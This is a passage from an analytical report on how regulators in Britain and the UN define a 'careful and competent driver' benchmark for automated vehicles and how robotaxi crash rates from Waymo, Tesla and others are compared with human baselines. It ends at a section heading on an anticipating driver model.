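The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. No final statement had followed by October, when techUK, the technology industry's trade association, wrote in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the Department still had to analyse the responses and Parliament had to approve the result. But companies that want to run driverless pilots on British roads already have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, as Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* explains.

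### What the public understood by the phrase

Before drafting the principles, the government paid for research into how people understand "careful and competent". Two consultancies, DG Cities and Reed Mobility, ran the workshops described in the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026). They held two each in Leicester, the smaller city of Stirling, and the rural area around Acle in Norfolk. Drivers and non-drivers met separately, and 84 people took part. Participants watched a video about automated vehicles, questioned an expert, sorted driving scenarios and discussed what evidence would convince them. They also answered surveys before and after.

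Participants could easily list things a careful and competent driver does, such as anticipating hazards and leaving space for cyclists, but they had much more trouble saying how good such a driver is. Most participants who drove thought most British drivers already qualified, but none of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed. In the Stirling non-driver group, one view was that half of all drivers are careful and competent, while another was that automated vehicles should be better than the top 5%.

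Participants also disagreed about what "careful and competent" meant, and one complained of "15 different opinions about what it means". Some rural drivers took "careful" to describe an attitude and "competent" to describe knowledge and obedience to rules, and a few would have replaced "careful" with "safe" because it sounded easier to measure. A driver in Stirling pointed out that a 17-year-old who had just passed the test could be careful and competent without having faced the situations that come up in 30 years of driving. Others thought the phrase left out consideration for other people, or common sense.

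Before the workshops, 38% of respondents thought the phrase "careful and competent driver" was a reasonable benchmark for automated vehicles, and 45% were unsure. Afterwards, 73% thought it reasonable and 17% were unsure. During the workshops, the organisers showed a graph that placed the careful and competent driver well above the average one. Participants accepted the phrase once they understood it that way, so the rise mostly reflects support for that interpretation.

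The explanation also described a stricter standard than the draft statement does. The researchers recommended criteria under which the phrase would mean only "the very best drivers". Three months later, the Department for Transport claimed only that such a driver is better than average, and its data principle excludes people who are impaired, distracted or breaking the rules. In the example of impaired miles, unimpaired driving makes up 95% of the total, which is too large a share to represent only the very best drivers. The 73% is therefore weak evidence that the public would accept the draft standard, even leaving aside the small and unrepresentative sample.

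### The UN rules of June 2026

International vehicle rules now use the same driver as the standard for comparison, but reverse the order of the words describing that driver. In June 2026, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) forum on vehicle rules voted for identical rules on automated driving under two treaties. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but doesn't require members to accept one another's approvals. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

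Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Objections from more than one-fifth of them, or at least 13 of the 62, would stop the regulation. UNECE officials expect it to take effect in January 2027.

The draft global regulation of January 2026 requires an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The regulation presents the driver standard as a "general concept", so a manufacturer cannot simply look up a crash rate or a group of drivers to beat.

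Guidance for manufacturers and approval authorities is meant to fill the gap. A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (ADS stands for automated driving system) would require the manufacturer to explain how it determines and applies the concept, taking national differences into account. The manufacturer could define a reference driver, rely on a set of behaviours or combine the two, and the authority should not presume that either approach is better. Any data about a population of drivers would have to be selected, processed and interpreted appropriately. In a May 2026 proposal for the same document, Britain had suggested naming the two approaches.

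The forum was due to consider the guidance in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027, according to the September meeting report quoted with UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists the version submitted for the November session, dated 13 November. If the regulation takes effect in January as expected, the first manufacturers could apply for approval about two months before any guidance on the driver standard is final.

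Leaving the explanation to the manufacturer suits a technology whose designs differ widely, but it also lets the company seeking approval choose the human its system must outperform. The authority has to be able to reject a choice that sets the bar too low. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in others without further controls, so a weak comparison accepted in one country could affect the others.

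### A reference driver or a list of behaviours

In a reference-driver approach, the developer specifies a human driver and asks how that driver would fare in the same traffic as the software. The reference may be a population of drivers in accident records or a mathematical model of a driver braking and steering. The developer then compares outcomes, such as crashes per million miles or the share of sudden hazards that end in a collision. The value of the comparison depends on whether the data or model represent careful and competent drivers.

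In a behaviour-based approach, an examiner checks whether the vehicle does what such a driver would do, for example slowing near a school, leaving room for a cyclist and not hesitating halfway into a roundabout. Britain's driving-test agency and its vehicle-approval agency have adapted the framework that driving examiners use into a set of competencies for automated vehicles, initially to judge applications to run commercial pilots.

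The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a method that combines the two for systems that keep a car in its lane. The Department for Transport reports that RDW defines a careful and competent driver as one proficient enough to enter the examiner training programme at CBR, the Dutch driving-test organisation. Assessors would compare the system's driving with that level in several categories taken from human driving standards. This definition is more precise than "careful and competent" alone, and probably describes a driver well above average. It still gives no crash rate, because trainee examiners are not selected by how often they crash.

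Assessors can check a list of behaviours before a vehicle has driven millions of miles, and investigators can use the same list later to judge a single incident. Members of the public in the British workshops also described good driving by what a driver does, and rarely mentioned casualty figures. They did not consider an uneventful journey good enough if the driver had broken rules.

A driving test works for people because the examiner can assume many abilities that the test doesn't check. A candidate who handles 40 minutes of ordinary traffic well will almost certainly also recognise a person lying in the road. The same performance from software gives no such assurance, and Waymo's recalls over school buses and flooded roads show the kind of gap that can remain. A list of tests written for human candidates therefore needs many additions to cover abilities that no examiner would think to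 check in a person.

The Department for Transport reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers and the roads will become safer. The first inference, from each vehicle's behaviour to the fleet's safety, is plausible but unproven, since two drivers can pass the same driving test and still crash at different rates. The Act provides a check by requiring the Secretary of State to assess the fleet's actual performance every year. The workshop researchers recommended basing the principles on behaviours but also asked the government to define outcome measures.

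### Dangerous roads

Suppose a country has five times the crash rate of its neighbour. If software only has to match the country's average driver, it could crash five times as often as the neighbour's average driver and still be approved. But requiring the neighbour's rate could keep out software that would prevent most of the country's crashes.

The difficulty eases once the causes are separated. Suppose unlit roads and worn-out vehicles double the crash rate, and drivers who speed, drink or ignore signals multiply it by another 2.5. A careful and competent driver on those roads would have twice the neighbour's crash rate:

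| Reference human | Crash rate (neighbour = 1) |
|---|---|
| Average driver in this country | 5 |
| Careful and competent driver in this country | 2 |
| Average driver in the neighbouring country | 1 |

The middle figure, 2, is the most defensible starting point because it allows for potholes but not for bad local driving. It also fits the British principle that human data should come from comparable places but from people who follow the rules. New automated cars should probably have to do somewhat better than 2, though, because part of the doubling came from worn-out vehicles that they would replace.

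### Taxis and private cars

A robotaxi takes the place of a taxi driver on some trips and of a private driver on others. Suppose taxi drivers crash at a rate of 0.8, unimpaired private drivers at 1 and all private drivers together at 1.45. If 60% of the robotaxi's miles replace taxis and 40% replace private cars, the driving it replaces has an average rate of:

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.45 = 1.06

A robotaxi with a rate of 1 would slightly reduce crashes overall and match the unimpaired private driver, but it would crash 25% more often than the taxi drivers it replaces. Real taxi drivers might do better or worse than these figures, since they have more practice but also work long hours.

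Passengers in a self-driving taxi can reasonably expect it to be at least as safe as a taxi with a human driver. Pedestrians are exposed to the same car whether it is used as a taxi or privately, so a lower standard for private use would be hard to justify to people outside the vehicle. A common minimum for every self-driving car therefore makes sense, and a city that licenses taxis could add a professional-driver standard for passenger services.

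### Obeying every rule and causing more harm

An automated car that brakes sharply whenever it is unsure may never break a rule, but other drivers will run into the back of it. Suppose that over a given distance human drivers are involved in 200 injury crashes and are at fault in 100 of them. Over the same distance, automated cars are at fault in only 20 but are struck by other people 220 times:

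| | At fault | Not at fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Automated cars | 20 | 220 | 240 |

The cars cause 80% fewer crashes in the legal sense but are involved in 20% more. A comparison with the Law Commissions' second option, a driver who does not cause a fault accident, would cover only the first column and leave out the 120 extra crashes in the second. Those crashes should count even if a manufacturer objects that other people's mistakes are not its responsibility. Good driving includes allowing for such mistakes, and the baseline of 200 already includes the crashes they cause for human drivers.

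Rural drivers in the British workshops worried that rigid rule-following would frustrate people into unsafe manoeuvres, and they expected an automated car to cross a road marking when safety required it. An assessor applying the draft principles would catch some of the harm, because they cover smooth and predictable driving as well as obedience to the law. In its response, techUK asked for flexibility in applying the principles, with behaviour judged in context. That is sensible for a car that crosses a white line to pass a fallen tree, but an assessor also needs total crash figures to find out whether a car that drives lawfully and smoothly is still causing injuries.

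### Whether a good human driver is too low a bar

Several respondents to the British government's call for evidence thought that equivalence to a careful and competent driver was too low a standard, undemanding even for people and unambitious for machines. In the rural non-driver workshop, one participant was only half convinced by the benchmark and wanted a slightly higher one that did not depend on what humans do. Participants there also drew comparisons with other professions, such as surgery, to argue that automated systems should exceed human standards.

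Much of a good driver's remaining risk arises because people cannot look in every direction at once and need time to react. If an automated car's sensors detect a child behind a parked van and the car still hits her, the fact that no person could have seen her is a poor defence. Workshop participants expected automated cars to have faster reactions and all-round vision, as well as to drive carefully and competently.

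The standard can also remove only so much harm. The British government wants 65% fewer people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 2035. In the example of impaired miles, replacing every driver with software as safe as an unimpaired person would cut crashes by only 31%. Better roads and other measures will have to contribute in any case, but automation no safer than an unimpaired person would contribute less than it could.

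Some automated cars already seem to be much safer than human drivers. The Department for Transport cites Waymo research that found its American fleet had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025. If the hypothetical figures for impaired driving applied there, the fleet's crash rate would be about 0.22 times that of an unimpaired driver, and a competitor could crash more than four times as often as Waymo and still match that driver. The Department cautions that the findings come from one company and may not apply to others or to Britain.

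The Department's main reply is that nobody has defined a standard higher than "careful and competent". When it asked how a driver above that standard would behave, respondents mostly named behaviours that others had already listed for a careful and competent driver. Industry respondents called a higher standard unrealistic and impossible to measure. The Department adds that national requirements beyond the UN rules would slow authorisation and delay the safety benefits. techUK supports the proposed standard, calling it demanding and materially higher than that of the average driver.

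The argument about delay has force because waiting generally does harm. The argument about definition is weaker, because the Department concedes that its call for evidence produced no clear definition of careful and competent driving either. Vagueness alone can't rule out a higher standard if it doesn't rule out the lower one. The draft principles also don't always meet the careful and competent standard. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, which discusses their law firm's reply to the consultation, Clinch and Chamberlayne object that asking vehicles to be "considerate around" vulnerable road users sounds weaker than that standard.

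A higher standard could be a numerical margin, which the Department has declined to set for now. It could also start with particular abilities in which machines ought to be better than human drivers. For example, a regulator could require a car to respond to any pedestrian its sensors can detect, even one no human driver could see. Testers could check this on a track with dummies, without first agreeing on how often good drivers crash.

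## Measuring human performance from accident records

A regulator who has chosen a reference human can estimate the baseline by dividing the number of crashes those people have by the distance they drive. Comparing software with people then requires crash and mileage figures for both. Police and highway agencies record the human figures for all drivers, so most comparisons use the average driver. The choices behind these figures can make the same fleet look safer or more dangerous than people.

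Researchers from robotaxi companies, insurers and universities met in Washington in January 2024 to discuss how to make those choices. The resulting paper, *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), makes fifteen recommendations on valid data, open reporting and careful interpretation. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The paper's authors included employees of Waymo and Cruise, whose cars such studies evaluate, and of the reinsurer Swiss Re and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. Where researchers cannot remove a bias, the paper advises them to test how much it matters or to err towards underestimating the software's safety.

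*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which IIHS released in July 2026, follows much of this advice. It compares driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. The study is still a preprint and relies on mileage that Waymo published, but Waymo did not write it, and readers can redo most of the steps from its tables.

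### Choosing the outcome

Comparing human and AI accident records requires a serious outcome that happens often enough to measure and is defined the same way in both. Deaths are still too rare in robotaxi fleets. Minor bumps are frequent, but people seldom report them. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* cites an estimate from 2024 or earlier that human ride-hail drivers crash once per 15,414 miles, or about 65 times per million miles. That estimate rests partly on non-conservative assumptions. The rate of police-reported crashes in the IIHS study is about 4 per million miles, and Waymo puts the human rate of serious-injury crashes in its cities at 0.21 per million miles.

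Tow-aways are a misleading measure of severity here, because a light knock can disable a robotaxi's sensors, so that it needs a tow where a person would have driven home. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in US federal reports in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, against 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. If tows depended only on damage, the pattern would probably be reversed, because the other party usually hits the automated vehicle.

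Injury counts have a different problem, because robotaxis often travel empty. This benefits the public by putting fewer people at risk, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a car with nobody in it. Of those 31 crashes, 25 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 in which the car had passengers. A smaller share of automated crashes than human crashes injure someone, and Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference.

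Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes as their main outcome and injury crashes as a second one. This gave them enough events to analyze, but avoiding ordinary crashes does not guarantee avoiding severe ones equally well. Scanlon and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating from one severity to another, because minor and serious crashes often have different causes.

### Matching places, years, roads and vehicles

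Crash rates vary so much between places that a national average is a poor baseline for a fleet in four cities. Teoh and colleagues used human crashes from the police databases of Arizona, California and Texas, limited to the same urban areas and years as Waymo's driving. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways at the time, so the researchers removed both freeway crashes and freeway miles from the human data. Removing only the crashes would have understated the human crash rate.

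The comparison did not match vehicle types or times of day, because the human mileage data are not broken down that way. Passenger vehicles account for more than 90% of urban miles, so including trucks probably made little difference. Geography is a larger concern, because Waymo drove mainly within San Francisco, while the human figures cover an urban area that includes Oakland and other nearby places. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. That suggests different driving conditions, but without mileage for each speed limit, nobody can say how much the difference affected the rates.

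The mix of cities also differs, with San Francisco accounting for 32% of Waymo's miles but only 12% of the human miles. Multiplying the human crash rate in each city and year by the miles Waymo drove there gives about 206 expected crashes for human drivers, so Waymo's 64 are 69% fewer. The published reduction is 68%, so the mix of cities hardly matters here, though it could matter a great deal for another fleet.

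### Correcting for unreported human crashes

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles, which until June 2025 included almost any physical contact. Records of human drivers' crashes are less complete. According to Waymo, NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that damage only property are never reported to the police.

One way to correct for underreporting is to raise the human crash count. If police hear about only 68% of injury crashes, dividing the reported number by 0.68 increases it by 47%. For property damage the correction is larger and less certain. Waymo gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% elsewhere on the same page, citing the same government research for both. The first figure multiplies the reported crashes by 2.5 and the second by 3.3, so the choice changes the human rate by about a third.

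Teoh and colleagues instead reduced the count for automated cars. They began with 1,692 federal reports from several companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded 239 that had not happened on a public road, were not crashes, or had happened while a person was driving. Two more had unusable descriptions, so 736 remained.

For each of these incidents, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. A deployed airbag always made a crash reportable. A complaint of pain generally did not if the person then left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree on each answer, and all three discussed the rest. They judged 80 incidents reportable and 79 possibly reportable, together 22% of the total. They kept the possibly reportable incidents in the count, which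 counts against the automated cars. Waymo accounted for 89 of the 159 incidents, 64 of them without a human driver in the car.

The effect of this judgement is enormous. Before it, the researchers had 372 driverless Waymo incidents:

| Driverless Waymo incidents counted | Per million miles | Compared with the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|
| All 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| The 64 judged reportable or possibly reportable | 1.28 | 68% lower |
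| Only the 25 judged clearly reportable | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is not a fair comparison because it sets every known collision, however minor, against only the crashes reported to police. But the rule that replaces it is subjective, and other people might have chosen a different cutoff.

As a check, the researchers looked at whether each federal report mentioned police involvement. The reports mentioned it for 68% of the crashes they had judged clearly reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. The researchers conclude that their method was conservative, since many crashes they counted may never have reached the police. However, 16% of the 577 rejected incidents is about 92, more than the number of police-involved crashes they accepted. An officer may have stopped only because a robotaxi was blocking the road, but some of the 92 could have produced a police report.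 Adding all 92 would raise the number of crashes counted by 58%. If the driverless Waymo count rose in the same proportion, to about 101, Waymo's driverless crash rate would still be about 50% below the human rate.

As a different check, Jang had a language model apply a written rule to the crash descriptions. On a comparable set of incidents, the model labelled 26.8% reportable or possibly reportable, against 21.6% for the IIHS researchers. Applying the higher share proportionally to Waymo's driverless crashes would give about 79 crashes and a reduction of 61%. But the model's label changed in about 18% of tests when Jang edited details that were irrelevant under the rule. The model also missed 18% of crashes with a deployed airbag because the company's description didn't mention it. Teoh and colleagues took airbag deployments from a separate field in the federal data, which avoids this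 error.

### Obtaining the miles

Teoh and colleagues took human drivers' mileage from the Federal Highway Administration's estimates for each urban area. They could use only Waymo's mileage for driverless cars, because American companies do not have to publish theirs and no other operator had released enough. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes judged at least possibly reportable, but IIHS cannot calculate its crash rate without enough mileage data.

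The human estimates are rough. The official mileage for Phoenix fell from 24.3 billion in 2023 to 19.8 billion in 2024 while the number of crashes hardly changed, which raised the human crash rate from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles. In San Francisco, the mileage rose by more than a quarter and the crash rate fell. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in reporting. In the calculation weighted by Waymo's miles, replacing the 2024 rates for both cities with those from 2023 removes about 21 expected human crashes in Phoenix and adds about 9 in San Francisco, which lowers the reduction only from 69% to 67%.

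Crashes and miles must also refer to the same unit. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts a crash whenever one of its cars is involved, so the comparable human rate should count every vehicle in a crash. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet with 1.9 instead of 3.3 makes it look more than 70% worse than it is.

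When a company does not publish its mileage, researchers can still compare the types of crashes that its cars and human drivers have. Among rear-end crashes above a severity threshold, Jang found that automated vehicles hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. Human drivers hit and are hit equally often. This is consistent with the IIHS finding that Waymo's rate of running into the vehicle ahead was 91% below the human rate. But comparing crash types does not show how often a fleet crashes. Even with mileage data, the baseline must come from comparable places and conditions, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out.

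### Computing the rate and its uncertainty

With the choices made, the calculation takes two divisions:

64 crashes ÷ 49.96 million miles = 1.28 per million miles for Waymo

901,525 crashes ÷ 221,992 million miles = 4.06 per million miles for people

Waymo's rate is 0.32 times the human rate, or 68% lower.

The count of 64 crashes is subject to chance. If crashes happen independently at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the exact 95% interval for the expected number is about 49 to 82. If 49 crashes were expected, 64 or more would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if 82 were expected, 64 or fewer would be equally unlikely. Dividing these limits by the miles driven gives 0.99 to 1.64 crashes per million miles. If we treat the human rate as exact, which is reasonable for random error because the rate is based on 900,000 crashes, the reduction is between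 60% and 76%. Teoh and colleagues give almost the same range, 60% to 75%.

The interval covers only chance variation, not mistakes in judging which crashes people would have reported, errors in the human mileage, or differences between the streets Waymo used and those in the human data. The pessimistic assumption about police involvement gives a reduction of 50%, which is outside the interval. The interval also assumes that crashes are independent, which would be false if a faulty software update caused several of them. The 64 crashes come from several versions of the software, so the average may not describe the version now on the road.

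Smaller samples make the city figures much less certain:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

In San Francisco, the same method gives a reduction of between 4% and 58%. In Austin, two crashes are consistent with anything from a rate 87% below the human rate to one nearly four times as high, so the result is almost uninformative. Arizona also had a lower threshold for police-reported property damage, $300 compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, which probably raises the human rate in Phoenix and makes Waymo look better there.

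In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but that current data would not allow continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues call their method unsustainable because three people cannot keep reading every report as fleets grow. They want NHTSA to require monthly mileage reports and to record crashes in the same categories it uses for human drivers.

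### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo publishes its own, larger comparison, covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. It counts crashes that involve injuries or airbag deployments, which avoids most of the judgement about minor crashes. The rates below are per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
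| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles on ordinary streets in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury count to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Without this correction, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the airbag or serious-injury counts for underreporting.

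In San Francisco, geography probably explains more of the gap between the Waymo and IIHS human baselines than unreported injuries do. Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported injuries raises it only to 1.87, less than a third of Waymo's. In Phoenix, the same correction would close the gap by raising the IIHS figure from 1.33 to 1.96, against Waymo's 1.95. Waymo's San Francisco baseline probably reflects dense city streets, while IIHS averaged over a much wider region. If so, the 35% reduction that IIHS found in San Francisco understates how well Waymo's cars did compared with human drivers on the same streets.

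The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on very few events. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes than expected, which implies it had about three where human drivers would have had 58. A Poisson interval for three events gives a reduction of 85% to 99%. That is a strong result, but it doesn't allow for errors in the baseline. Empty cars cannot easily explain the airbag result, since Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside.

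Waymo has an obvious interest in the answer, but it publishes the underlying counts for others to recalculate, and peer-reviewed journals have published its methods. It also chooses which results to emphasise, and in June 2025 it refocused its website on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). Severe crashes are less likely to go unreported, which is a good reason to focus on them, but the choice can also make the fleet look better. In an earlier comparison by Waymo researchers over 7.1 million miles, the reduction was 80% for injury crashes and 55% for police-reported ones. Waymo still offers results for minor crashes as a download.

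### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are an alternative to police reports, because an injured person or the owner of a damaged car has a reason to seek payment whether a person or software was driving. Waymo and Swiss Re used claims to estimate how often people driving in the same areas would have been liable. NBC Bay Area's *Waymo's self-driving cars tout better safety record than humans* reports the results for 25.3 million driverless miles up to July 2024. Waymo had nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26.

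Those counts are 88% and 92% lower. With only two injury claims, a Poisson interval for the second reduction runs from 72% to 99%, treating the expected 26 as exact. Compared with crash counts, claims give more weight to collisions for which the driver may be responsible. This is useful for judging driving, but it can leave out crashes that a car provokes and another driver pays for. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance, acknowledged that payouts have many causes besides responsibility. For instance, a company might settle a claim to protect its reputation when a private driver would contest it.

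The police-record, airbag and claims methods have different weaknesses, but Waymo does much better than the average driver on all three. That agreement is better evidence than any one of the percentages, though the results aren't fully independent, because all three calculations use Waymo's mileage and Waymo took part in two of them.

### Nine Tesla crashes

Press coverage of Tesla's robotaxis shows how the same procedure goes wrong when most of its steps are skipped. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs) used figures first published by the news site Electrek. Tesla had reported nine crashes in Austin between July and November 2025 over roughly 500,000 miles, or one every 55,000 miles. Jacobs compared this with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one every 200,000 after allowing for unreported crashes.

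The correction alone changes Tesla's rate from nine times the human rate to 3.6 times. The human figure also looks like a rate per crash instead of per crashed vehicle, since 1.9 crashes per million miles is one every 530,000. IIHS's figure for crashed vehicles in Austin in 2024 was 3.48 per million miles, or one every 290,000, which gives yet another answer:

| Tesla crashes counted | Human crash rate | Tesla rate compared with people |
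|---|---|---|
| All 9 | 1 per 500,000 miles | 9 times |
| All 9 | 1 per 200,000 miles | 3.6 times |
| All 9 | 3.48 per million miles | 5.2 times |
| 2 of the 9 | 3.48 per million miles | 1.1 times |

The last row assumes that 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough to report, as in the IIHS sample. The true share is probably higher, because NHTSA had raised its reporting threshold by then. Outsiders can't determine the share from the crash descriptions, because Tesla redacted most of them. The nine crashes include one in a parking lot, which IIHS would have excluded, and a collision with an animal at 27 mph.

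Even if all nine crashes belong in the count, the true rate could, by chance alone, be anywhere from 2.4 to 9.8 times the Austin rate. If only two belong, it could be anywhere from about a seventh of the human rate to four times it. Each car also carried a safety monitor in the front passenger seat who could intervene, so the crash count reflects the software and the monitor together and might have been higher without monitors.

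The figures give a regulator reason to ask Tesla for full reports and exact mileage. They don't establish that its software drives worse than people or support a claim that it drives better. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) describes how researchers working with earlier Tesla data lacked independent figures and had to rely on rates that manufacturers chose to publish. National baselines were unsuitable, it explains, because of differences in roads, vehicle age and the definition of a crash.

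### Separating the driver from the car

Robotaxis are newer than most cars on the road, and their equipment may account for part of their safety record. The hypothetical fleet whose whole 10% gain came from automatic emergency braking is an extreme case, which Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. For example, if modern safety equipment reduces a human driver's crash rate from 1 to 0.8, and software driving the same car has a rate of 0.9, half of the equipment's gain is lost when the software drives.

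Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall, which estimated after adjustment that early users of a driver-assistance feature had 11% more crashes with it on than with it off. The cars were still said to be much safer than the American fleet as a whole, which had less safety equipment on average. Comparing them with the fleet would therefore have hidden the feature's apparent effect on crashes.

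The most direct test compares the same model of car with the automation on and off. Both sets of miles must come from similar roads, weather and times of day, because people tend to switch automation on where driving is easy. If the crash rate under matched conditions is higher with the automation on, any safety gain comes from the car rather than the software. A robotaxi may have few miles with a person driving normally, and its company's test drivers are not ordinary motorists, so the next best comparison is with people driving recent cars that have similar equipment.

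Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's claims with those for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these newer cars, compared with 88% and 92% fewer than the average driver. These figures imply that people in the newer cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average driver. Newer equipment may not explain all of that difference, because people who buy new cars may also drive differently.

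Automatic braking alone is too weak to account for Waymo's results. Waymo estimates that it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes. Fitting it to every car that lacked it would therefore prevent only about one crash in eight. That could make a worse driver appear 10% better, but it could not produce a 68% advantage. A regulator should insist on the comparison with similar cars when a company claims a small improvement. It should also do so when the claim concerns injuries, because newer cars protect their occupants better in a crash.

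## Testing against a modelled human in dangerous moments

A robotaxi fleet can drive for years before it has enough serious crashes to compare with people's, but its developer needs some evidence of how it compares before it drives at all. To get that evidence, the developer can simulate a dangerous moment, such as a car swerving into the lane ahead, once with the automated system in control and once with a mathematical model of a human driver. Both drivers start at the same speed, in the same place and with the same warning.

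This kind of test measures failures per demand, so it needs no mileage figures, and the tester can repeat it with thousands of slightly different gaps and speeds. But the modelled driver sets the target, so an error in the model becomes an error in the target. If the modelled driver brakes a quarter of a second later than a real driver would at 60 km/h, the software can take about four metres more to stop than the real driver and still meet the target.

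### The driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which hold a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's intervention. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations, 2020). An annex to the text, published by UNECE, gives guidance on three dangerous situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. The annex provides two models for working out whether a competent and careful human driver could have avoided the collision.

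The simpler one, called here the reaction model, only brakes. Cars wander a little within their lanes, so the model ignores the other car's sideways movement up to 0.375 metres from the lane's centre. Beyond that, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start slowing down. Braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when another car moves in front of it at 40 km/h. The closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.56 m/s. If full braking arrived at once after the 1.15 seconds of delay, the modelled driver would need this gap to avoid a collision:

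5.56 × 1.15 + 5.56² ÷ (2 × 7.59) = 6.4 + 2.0 = 8.4 metres

The gradual build-up of braking adds about 1.6 metres, so the model as UNECE wrote it needs a gap of about 10 metres. The shorter formula is convenient for checking results by hand, but relying on it would demand more of the software than the regulation does. In both versions, most of the gap closes before the brakes come on. Half a second of extra delay would add 2.8 metres, which is more than the braking distance in the shorter formula.

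The regulation's 2021 text, as reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, normally requires an automated car travelling at 60 km/h to stay at least 26.7 metres behind the vehicle in front. A cut-in at 10 metres leaves it little more than a third of that distance.

### Collisions that count as unpreventable

If the other car cuts in 12 metres ahead, the modelled driver avoids a collision, so the software has to avoid one too. At 8 metres, the modelled driver crashes. UNECE classes that collision as unpreventable, and the software may also crash without failing the comparison.

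Some limit of this kind is necessary, because a tester could otherwise fail any vehicle by making another car appear one metre in front of it. But the limit is based on human reflexes, and software can react faster. With the same brakes and a delay of 0.2 seconds, an automated car would need a gap of 4.7 metres to stop in time. UNECE expects automated systems to prevent some of the collisions that it calls unpreventable by human standards, but the comparison doesn't require this. For gaps between 4.7 and 10 metres, a manufacturer could therefore submit a system that hits the other car when a better one would have stopped. Below 6.4 metres, the modelled driver hits the other car before starting to brake, so the comparison doesn't require the system to reduce the impact either.

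The regulation also requires more generally that the system be free from unreasonable risk, which UNECE defines as an overall level of risk higher than that of a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". This stops a manufacturer from ignoring unpreventable collisions altogether. A car that crashed at full speed in every one of them might fail this comparison if a careful driver would have reduced the speed of some impacts. Still, both requirements are set at human performance, so neither obliges a manufacturer to use the full speed of its sensors and brakes.

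### A model that anticipates
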